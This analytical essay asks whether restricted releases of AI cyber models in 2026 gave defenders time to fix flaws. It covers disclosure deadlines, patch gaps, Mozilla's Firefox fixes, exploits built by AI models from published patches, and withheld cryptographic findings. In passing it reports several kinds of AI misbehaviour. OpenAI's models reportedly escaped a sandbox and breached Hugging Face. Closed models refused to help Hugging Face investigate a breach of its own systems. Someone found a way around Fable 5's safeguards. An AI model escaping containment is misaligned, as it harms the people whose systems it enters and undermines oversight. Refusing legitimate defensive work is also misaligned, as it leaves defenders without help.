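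Shevlane and Dafoe ask first whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and then whether they could use it. Publication makes the most difference to people skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. For defenders, it matters whether they already know of the danger, how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to spread.

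Software does well by these standards because a programmer can often write a repair within weeks, and many machines install it automatically. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete solution was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand around the world. Nuclear research is worse still, since a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build defenses such as bunkers.

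Shevlane and Dafoe expected many misuses of AI to resemble the lock problem, because they exploit social habits. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's trust in familiar voices. That trust is useful, and no software update can remove it. Warning the public that text or speech may be fake also does harm if people then stop believing what is true.

Their argument implies that a delay produces the least preparation when no remedy exists, unless researchers use the time to invent one. The case for secrecy is also strong then, because publishing can do great harm. A developer may therefore be right to withhold a capability even if doing so only postpones the harm.

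Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask which decision they want the whole field to make. But when a single developer is choosing how long to wait, what other groups are likely to do still matters, because it determines how much time defenders get.

### How much repair fits into an interval

A small model shows how the same interval can be ample for one kind of machine and nearly useless for another. Suppose defenders take *f* months to find and fix a flaw, after which users update half of the remaining machines every $\tau$ months. If the capability spreads after *L* months, the unprotected share is

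$$u = 2^{-(L-f)/\tau} \quad \text{for } L \ge f.$$

If *L* is shorter than *f*, every machine is still unprotected. The figures in this table are invented:

| System | *f* | $\tau$ | Unprotected at 6 months | At 7 months | At 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 1 | 1 | 3% | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| Office server | 2 | 3 | 40% | 31% | 10% |
| Hospital equipment | 3 | 12 | 84% | 79% | 59% |

Six months is enough for most browsers, but hospital equipment would need 63 months to get down to the same 3%. No open-weight interval since GPT-2 has been nearly that long. One extra month helps the office servers most, because most browsers are already safe by then and most hospital equipment would still lack an update.

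Faster installation can replace a longer delay. If hospitals updated half of their remaining machines every six months instead of every twelve, 71% would be unprotected at month six, the same share as after a nine-month delay at the old speed. A health ministry may find it easier to pay for technicians than to persuade every AI developer in the world to wait three more months.

Even a small share of unprotected computers can be dangerous, because an intruder may need only one. If each of 20 computers in an office independently has a 3% chance of running an old browser, there is about a 46% chance that at least one does. The harm therefore need not fall in proportion to the number of unprotected machines.

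The model also assumes that attackers learn nothing from the repair. In practice, they can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out the flaw. The *patch gap* is the time between when others can see a security fix and when users install it. Willis (2025) of Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, writes that a flaw is fixed for users only when they have installed the update.

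Silvanovich (2026) reports in *Policy and Disclosure* that by November 2026 the team considered it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the fix appears. On that assumption, the invented hospital equipment would be exposed from month three, when its maker published the fix, even though the withheld capability did not spread until month six. Hospitals with such equipment need other protection during the gap, such as disconnecting it from the internet or switching off the faulty function.

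### Attackers with other routes

The interval *L* also varies between people and organizations. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable capability. A state agency may be able to steal weights or use a foreign model, while a small charity that maintains important software can't, so restriction can delay the charity for longer than the agency.

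Commey models a period in which selected defenders have the model before everyone else. It gives them a real head start only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of $\mu$ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of $\lambda$, and the public release comes after *L* years, the chance of success is

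$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)L}\right).$$

Commey's baseline assumes that well-resourced attackers need about 1.05 years on average ($\lambda = 0.95$). If defenders need six months on average and the release comes after six months, they succeed 52% of the time. Doubling the delay to a year raises this to 64%, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 74%. These figures are based on assumptions rather than measurements, and they don't show that early release is better. Each of the four release policies Commey compared performed best under some assumptions.

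*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a stronger conclusion in favour of early access. It models a race in which defenders must find a flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only find the flaw and exploit it. In this race, defenders gain an advantage only if they get a new AI model first. If both sides get it on the same day, attackers still have less to do, and if neither side gets it, defenders are no further ahead.

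That result depends on attackers staying a generation behind during the early-access period, and Commey leaves it uncertain whether they would. Landolt and colleagues also took their estimates of each side's abilities from a panel of language models. The order of events in their model is persuasive, but the effect sizes deserve little weight.

### What disclosure deadlines add

Software security has long used deliberate delays. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker first and publishes the details after a fixed period. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008) models how long that period should be. Without a deadline, the maker typically takes longer to repair the flaw than is best for society, so the model's planner shortens the period to speed up the repair. A longer period does not always produce a better repair.

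*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) found that vendors are nearly two and a half times as likely to fix a flaw at any given moment once it has been published. If that chance stays constant over time, a company that would otherwise take ten weeks on average takes about four. This suggests a weakness in withholding a model with no end date, because defenders have no deadline. A rival will eventually end the delay by reproducing the model's capabilities, but defenders won't know the date in advance.

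Project Zero has enforced a 90-day disclosure deadline, and in 2021 it added 30 days for users to install a fix. Duo's *the tightrope walk of vulnerability disclosure windows and patch adoption* reports that makers had by then met the deadline for 95.9% of the flaws Project Zero found. A rigid deadline can also make a flaw public before it is fixed. eWeek reported that Project Zero, early in its history, published a Microsoft flaw two days before the company had planned to fix it.

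Willis (2021) had already announced a plan to shorten the 90-day deadline gradually, and AI has made that more urgent. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that attackers are increasingly likely to find the same ones. The team has dropped the extra 30 days. From February 2027 it will publish flaws 60 days after reporting them, and from January 2028 it will publish them after 30 days. It chose gradual steps because the products' makers warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unrepaired flaws, and that some companies might stop trying if they could not meet the deadline.

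Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a repair is available before it shares the full technical details. Project Zero thinks such a wait gives users a false sense of secrecy. If attackers can work out the flaw from a repair within hours, Project Zero is right, but the wait may still hold back less capable attackers.

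The shorter deadlines mean that secrecy now gives defenders less time, not that 30 days is enough to protect everyone. In the small model, even the browser has only just received its repair by day 30. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* likewise finds that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws cheaply. AI makes that condition more common. Anthropic makes exceptions for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a shared technical standard. It also acknowledges that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

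### Six conditions

A delay is likely to lower the later harm when the following conditions hold:

1. Defenders know the specific threat. OpenAI's warning that GPT-2 could write misleading news gave an editor nothing in particular to repair, whereas a report of one flaw in one program tells its maker where to start.
2. The people who must do the repairs get early access to the capability or its findings. A company that can find its flaws only with the withheld model can't start before it has that model.
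3. A remedy exists, or researchers can develop one in time. For the master keys, a longer warning would not have produced a cheap solution.
4. The remedy reaches most vulnerable systems within the interval. In the small model, protecting seven eighths of them takes *f* plus three times $\tau$, or 39 months for the hospital equipment.
5. Somebody pays for the work. Software makers tend to repair too slowly even when they have the money, and many open-source programs depend on volunteers. Anthropic offers some of them free scans and suggested repairs, and agrees on a manageable pace before it sends a project many findings.
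6. Attackers do not already have the capability. If they do, the delay may hold back only the defenders.

These conditions apply to each kind of defence separately. The same announcement can lead to preparation for browser users and postponement for hospitals.

### Alerting rivals and warning people without access

One objection is that announcing a withheld capability tells rivals what to build. This danger is now severe for individual software flaws. In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing its reports of software flaws within about a week of making them. According to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, the team said the announcements would not help attackers because they gave no technical details. A year later, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a programmer whose AI agents had found an exploit before a fix was public, starting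 only from a rough idea of the flaw.

A rival that hears of a new model still has to train one, which takes much longer. Cottier guessed that publishing GPT-3 brought the next discovery forward by about six months. That would be a large loss of time if defenders did nothing with the warning, but they can be better off if they use it. Suppose a capability would spread in twelve months if its developer stayed silent and in six if the developer announced it, and defenders would only know to start work after an announcement. In the small model, silence leaves every browser unprotected when the capability spreads, while an announcement leaves 3% unprotected. For hospital equipment, the announcement only reduces the unprotected share from 100% to 84%. Announcing Mythos probably didn't speed up rivals much, since OpenAI was already finishing a similar model.

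A warning can help people who can't use the model, unless their defence depends on finding unknown flaws. The objection that it is useless to them, which resembles Cohen's argument about detectors for GPT-2's text, is therefore too strong as a general rule. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure before AI that could find software flaws had spread. Organisations can also install backup power, or replace a vulnerable form of encryption, without seeing the attack.

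Defenders who need the model are at a disadvantage when only a few large companies receive it, and Mosk warns of such an asymmetry between firms in different countries. In Commey's baseline, defenders outside the selected group need about 1.4 years to find a substitute, roughly four months longer than well-resourced attackers. A public release after six months would give these defenders access almost a year sooner, but it would also give access to petty criminals who had no other way to get the capability.

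## What defenders did with the time after Mythos

Open-weight models came close to Mythos Preview about five to seven months after Anthropic announced it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the restricted release as giving defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities". Defenders found flaws very quickly, but fixing them took much longer. There are hardly any public figures on how many users installed the fixes.

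### Who got access, and when

Project Glasswing began mostly with large, rich companies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks among the first members. They scanned their own code with Mythos Preview, using up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers.

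Anthropic then widened access in stages:

| 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
| June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview |
| August | Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plans | Scans of their code by Mythos 5, without direct use of the model |
| October | Defenders accepted into a new scheme that absorbed Glasswing | One of three levels of access |

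Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the June group added more power, water and healthcare organisations, eight weeks after the software companies had started. That order makes some sense, because a water company usually can't fix software it has bought and must wait for the maker to do it. But such organisations also take the longest to install fixes. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement, when Glasswing had about 200 members, that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

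OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, began on 11 May, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. It combines OpenAI's models with Codex Security, a tool that looks for flaws in a company's code and helps fix them. Several launch partners, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, already had access to Mythos Preview.

OpenAI soon shifted its attention to repairs. When it expanded its Daybreak programme, it said that reports of flaws "on their own, do not protect anyone" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*). In August, OpenAI announced in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that more security companies would build its models into products their customers already used. Its *Daybreak* page also advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders.

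By August Anthropic had given $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. Its new fund for open-source security offered $35 million, all in credits. Credits pay for a model to read code and draft repairs, but not for the maintainer who has to check the result.

### Firefox in April

The best-documented success is Mozilla's browser, Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes in the April 2026 releases. That is about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026.

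| How Mozilla learned of the bug | Fixes in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as feeding the browser random input | about 37 |
| Reports from outside | 41 |

The use of AI to find flaws in Firefox began before Mozilla had Mythos. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers, searching Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Mozilla then built its own search system, in which an AI agent is given one part of the code, told that it contains a bug, and asked for a test that triggers the bug. The agent can run the test, so it can discard suspected bugs that turn out not to exist. Engineers then remove duplicates,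 judge how serious each bug is, and write, check and ship a fix. More than 100 people contributed code.

This system let Mozilla switch to Mythos Preview almost at once. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws for Firefox 150 as it had for Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The new model doesn't explain the whole increase, because Mozilla had also improved its system and run it on a larger scale.

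Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that normal browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. One such flaw is usually not enough to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, an isolated process with few permissions, and an attacker needs another flaw to escape it.

Firefox is a clear case of preparation. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in the browser about four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, and Firefox downloads its updates automatically. Someone with an equally good model in September could no longer use them against an up-to-date copy.

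Older defences also helped. Outside researchers had found several ways out of the sandbox that relied on the same kind of trick, and Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block it altogether. Mozilla's logs show that AI models tried the trick many times and failed. Mozilla didn't need advance knowledge of any particular flaw, or access to a withheld model, to make that change.

### Curl, and what the money bought

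The same model found little in curl, where only one of its five reports in the spring was a real security flaw, and a minor one. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl had published 34 more of Anthropic's reports by November. Of these, it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and still had nine to assess. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, traces these numbers to a LinkedIn post by curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, but could not check the post.

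Curl is a heavily audited program, whereas Firefox is an enormous one that runs code from every website its users visit. Most software probably falls between the two, so neither result is a good guide to how many flaws a scan will find elsewhere.

Epoch AI found that the number of publicly recorded serious flaws across 21 well-known organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Epoch's caution about the extra spending on the search also applies to this increase.

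Users benefit from a repaired flaw whether a better model or a bigger budget found it, but the difference matters for judging whether Anthropic needed to withhold the model. If public models could have found most of the same flaws for the same money, defenders needed the warning and the funding more than early access. There is some evidence for this. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for companies, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to repair over 2,100 flaws.

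### From 38,000 findings to 629 fixes

Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, but they don't publish a running total of repairs. Outsiders can follow only Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, which have a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The May figures for reports and fixes in this table come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

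| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Installed by users | no count | no count |

The first delay comes from checking the findings. Models can be wrong, so Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce each finding and write a report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings, about 17% of the total, and confirmed 94% of those as real. That rate includes bugs that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix. The models also overrate severity. In May, reviewers agreed that only 62% of the flaws Mythos Preview had rated high or critical were that severe.

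Human review could not keep up with the number of reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a service that offers projects free scans, and some projects ask for the results unchecked. Of the 5,087 reports that maintainers had received by November, 3,225 had gone out without an outside check. Skipping the check gets reports to maintainers sooner but leaves them to weed out the false alarms.

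Repair is slower still. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and by May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic sent about 650 reports a month, and maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports without a fix.

The real backlog is smaller, since some reports are wrong and others describe harmless bugs. Nearly half of the reports also appear to have been less than two months old in November, because Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted only 2,736 entries in Anthropic's public ledger on 8 September.

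VulnCheck called the results "a staggering failure". It counted 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, while Anthropic's figure was 629. KIberblick explains that maintainers had released repairs for 629 flaws, but the ledger listed only 217 of these as "fixed". The larger number is the better measure of repair, though it is still less than 2% of everything the models flagged. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and ends its article with an advertisement for its own products.

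VulnCheck observed that the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 two months later. It thinks that the longer a finding goes undisclosed, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Some duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own list. But if VulnCheck is right, a secret backlog protects users less each month, because the next person to find a flaw could be an attacker.

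Other finders had the same difficulty. As of August, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the 2,436 findings in its ledger. More money and staff can help. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, had fixed 400 open-source flaws through its Lightwell project by early October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). The companies using Claude Security also fixed flaws much faster than the open-source projects did, and Anthropic thinks this is largely because they were repairing their own code. Open-source repairs usually need a volunteer, who first has to receive and understand a stranger's report.

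### How repairs help attackers

Once developers have repaired a flaw, users still have to install the fix, and until they do, attackers can learn from it. Open-source developers often publish their changed code before they release the new version of the program. If the change adds a check that a piece of text fits into the memory set aside for it, anyone can see where the old version lacked that check. Companies such as Microsoft keep their code secret, but a skilled person can compare the old and new versions of the finished program instead.

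Turning a published fix into an exploit used to take experts weeks. The WannaCry worm, which damaged organisations around the world in 2017, spread 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI shortens this work. They gave Anthropic's models 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs on web pages. The models received the changed code and the versions from before and after each fix, but had no internet access.

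Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and turned eight into working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two exploits. For the fixes in this test, a median of 19 days passed between publication of the changed code and release of the new version, and users had no update to install during that time.

The test was easier than a real attack because the exploits targeted the JavaScript engine by itself. An attacker on a real computer would also have had to escape the sandbox. Xiao and colleagues also gave the models 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without its source code. Mythos Preview gained full control of the machine in eight cases, at an average cost of about $2,000. An attacker would first need some other way to run a program on the victim's computer. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited,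 yet Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them.

Even a fairly fast Windows update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's machines, and the forced restart comes on day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those machines got the update.

Open-weight models can now do similar work. In October, Epoch AI published a study of the patch gap that covered six releases and cost roughly $1,000 for each. Lambert (2026) quotes one of its results in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3, which anyone can run privately, to build a website that could steal files from a Firefox user's computer as soon as the user visited it. Mozilla had spent the spring repairing Firefox.

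A large repair campaign therefore protects people who install the fixes, but it also gives attackers changes to study for use against everyone else. Mozilla published 423 Firefox fixes in April and has since moved its minor releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Medical devices and factory equipment often can't be updated that frequently, because they run on old versions for years or can only stop for maintenance on fixed dates. Glasswing may have increased the short-term risk to their owners wherever it led to published fixes that they could not install.

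### Defenders without the model

Several security specialists thought restricting access hurt defenders more than attackers. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, argues that tight rules and filters make it harder for start-ups, independent researchers and companies outside the AI industry to build new defences. The programmer who blogs as antirez also wants defenders to have wide access to AI that finds bugs. He thinks leaks from AI companies are a bigger danger than open models, which come out after testing and some time after similar closed models go on sale.

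Hugging Face had a related problem in mid-2026, when closed models refused to help it investigate a breach of its own systems. An investigator has to examine malicious code and retrace the attacker's steps, which a filter can easily misclassify as planning an attack. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

*OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported OpenAI's admission on 22 July that its own models were responsible for the breach. Hugging Face had the skills to run a large model itself, but a hospital or small business probably would not. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer models with fewer restrictions to vetted defenders, but an organisation that applies only after a break-in may get access too late.

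### What Washington added in June

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government's actions amount to a licensing system in practice.

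Thirty days could be useful if officials searched important software for flaws and reported them to the developers. Serious flaws in open-source software took two weeks to fix on average, so many fixes could be ready before release, but users who are slow to update would not have installed them yet. If the government only tests the model, or keeps the flaws to itself, the month would not help defenders outside it.

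The second step was the export-control order of 12 June. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon had alerted White House officials to a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The White House then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found the ban too complicated to enforce user by user, so it withdrew both models until 1 July.

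Any extra time the order gave defenders was short, and they lost access to Mythos 5 for 19 days. The order also did not apply to Chinese models. SecureWorld's *Alert* dates the open release of GLM-5.2 to 13 June, the day after the order, though Epoch AI's data puts it on 16 June. GLM-5.2 was weaker than Mythos at carrying out complete attacks but already good at finding flaws.

Later that month the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned organisations that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concludes that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these abilities from adversaries. A warning to repair their systems was more useful than the export order to organisations that had never had access to Mythos.

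### October's wave of flaws

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, to around the end of August. Little seemed to happen for about a month. In October, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began to call the month "Black October". The affected software included PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code. At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Lambert, reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain.

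OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security company Calif found a critical PHP flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, as part of an OpenAI programme for open-source software. Calif's discovery therefore did not depend on an open-weight model, although the timing might suggest otherwise. Wiz, another security company, found the flaw independently. Both companies and PHP's maintainers then worked on it for about two months with companies such as Cloudflare, which prepared protections before the flaw became public.

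At least for PHP, October's bad news was therefore partly the result of defenders' work. The two months of secrecy also gave the maintainers time to write a fix and the network companies time to get ready to block attacks. The secrecy was still risky, because if two groups found the problem independently, a third could have found it and told nobody.

By 9 November, VulnCheck had found evidence that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. Most of these flaws may not have been very useful to criminals, or users may have installed the fixes in time. Attacks can also go unnoticed for months, so the number may rise.

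None of this evidence ties an incident in October to an open-weight model, but it does not rule out that one was used. An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented machine leaves no record with Z.ai, and an exploit usually contains no trace of the model used to help write it. Developers of closed models can search their records, so investigators will tend to find more cases involving closed models even if criminals prefer open ones.

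### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made the best-known argument that the danger had been exaggerated. Earlier, in April, his *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had criticised the alarm over open models but accepted that a Mythos-level open model was a harder case than GPT-4, because the threat to computer systems was no longer hypothetical.

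By early October he was more confident. People had predicted that a model like Mythos would do terrible damage in the wrong hands. He considered GLM-5.3 such a model, but more than a month after its weights came out, he saw little public evidence of change. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He thought there would have been more break-ins, but as an acceleration of existing trends.

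Some critics replied that nobody serious had predicted a catastrophe. Lambert found that the podcast host Rob Wiblin had spoken of "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model, and that Anthropic had warned that the consequences "could be severe". He thought the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" was closer to the truth, though the chaos had so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products.

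After the October disclosures, Lambert largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, and he noted that he is not a security expert. But he took the strain on responders as a sign that people were dealing with the problem. He also pointed out that an exploit like Epoch's is only one step in an attack, since the attacker must still lure people to the website.

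His argument has weak points. GLM-5.3 may not have been as good as Mythos Preview. It came close on ExploitBench, but Epoch AI's broader index put it level with closed models from before April. A month is also a short trial, because criminals need time to learn a new tool. WannaCry appeared almost two months after Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited.

The third weakness is the most serious. The software that GLM-5.3 faced in September had changed since April. Mozilla had removed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, and Glasswing's other members had been repairing their own products for months. A model that does little harm after these repairs might have done a great deal before them. CryptoSlate similarly argues that the danger to Firefox would have been much greater if an attacker had searched it with the same kind of model before Mozilla did.

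But preparation can't explain all of the calm. By November maintainers had fixed only one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and thousands more were waiting for review. If unrepaired flaws quickly led to disaster, these should have caused one. The absence of a disaster supports Lambert, at least if attackers could have used a fair share of those flaws.

Part of the disagreement is about how much damage to tolerate. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that criminals with open models may cause billions of dollars of damage, but argues that society can wait to see the harm before responding, which it could not do with a takeover by superintelligent AI. Someone who runs a hospital network might be less willing to wait.

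### The missing comparison

Nobody can know what would have happened in 2026 if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April or sold the model to everyone. The quiet September is consistent with both the view that Glasswing prevented serious harm and Lambert's view that there was not much harm to prevent. The busy October doesn't settle the question either, because researchers would have disclosed many critical flaws whether defenders had used the time well or just had better tools.

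Comparing organisations with and without early access does not fully isolate the effect of that access. Microsoft and Apple already had more staff and money than most companies before April, and their repairs also benefit customers outside Glasswing. Defenders could also use GPT-5.5 and other public models during the delay, so nobody can credit a repair in July to early access alone.

Better records of when attackers first used each flaw, and when its repair became public, could narrow the uncertainty. Anthropic's list includes one of the two exploited flaws, in the publishing program Ghost. If attackers first used it before the repair was public, they found it without the repair to guide them. If they started afterwards, the repair may have guided them, and faster installation would have helped more than a longer delay. These dates for a few hundred flaws, together with figures on how quickly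 users updated, would be much more informative than the total number of findings.

It is also still early. October's incidents happened before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model that AISI found comparable to Mythos 5.

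## Cryptographic findings withheld in late 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in 2026 are in the mathematics of encryption, and both companies reported them to the US government. Such a weakness affects every program that relies on that mathematics, and the lasting remedy is usually to replace the method everywhere. Mozilla, by contrast, could fix the flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox by changing Firefox.

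### What has to be replaced

The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, explains encryption with the padlock in a web browser. The padlock shows that the user's device has set up a connection whose data looks like gibberish to anyone who intercepts it.

To communicate privately, two computers that have never been in contact must agree on a secret key while others may be listening, which is called *key establishment*. They also need *digital signatures*, which prove who sent a message or published a program, as when a phone checks an update before installing it. Key establishment and signatures both rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Mathematicians have not proved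 that these problems are hard, but assume they are because decades of attempts to solve them have failed. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on such assumptions and that AI might break them.

A large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that most of today's key establishment and digital signatures rely on. No such machine exists yet, but the US standards agency, NIST (2024), finalised the first three "post-quantum" replacements in August 2024.

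Installing new encryption methods takes years because encryption sits in so many layers. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) lists network protocols, software libraries, special hardware, the certificate system that verifies websites' identities, and the applications that rely on them. A bank can't drop the old method while some of its customers' phones support nothing else. Owners have to replace equipment that has the old method built into a chip. Many organisations also have to find out where they use encryption before they can change it.

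### Two sets of results in one week

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers reporting an internal Claude model's results on lattices, the mathematical basis of two of the new standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, where finding the grid point nearest to a given position can be extremely hard. The two standards, ML-KEM for establishing keys and ML-DSA for making signatures, use *structured* lattices, whose repeating patterns make the keys smaller but may also help an attacker.

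One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, so it takes far fewer steps than an exponential attack on large enough problems, but that advantage may appear only at very large sizes. As an invented example, suppose an old attack takes $2^n$ steps on a problem of size $n$, and a new one takes $2^{(\log_2 n)^3}$. At $n = 256$, the new attack is much slower, with $2^{512}$ steps against $2^{256}$. At $n = 65{,}536$, it is much faster, with $2^{4096}$ against $2^{65536}$. An attack can therefore be a real mathematical advance without threatening anything in use.

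Goldwasser writes that the real attack would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems, and that it does not improve any known attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice cryptography. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic, however, was "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards" over the long run, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

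Two days after the lattice papers came out, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government systems, warned that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The warning was about other discoveries, but because the agency gave no details, many people assumed it meant the lattice papers.

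British officials clarified this the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers. The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. On 5 December the two companies confirmed in their joint statement that the findings were theirs and unrelated to the papers.

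| | Lattice papers | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Made public | 30 November, in full | 2 December, without details |
| Subject | Mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | Some cryptography in use today |
| Official view | Standards still secure | No "immediate and widespread threat" |

The last quotation comes from a joint statement by the NSA and two other US agencies. Neither the agencies nor the companies have named the affected algorithms or said how serious the weaknesses are.

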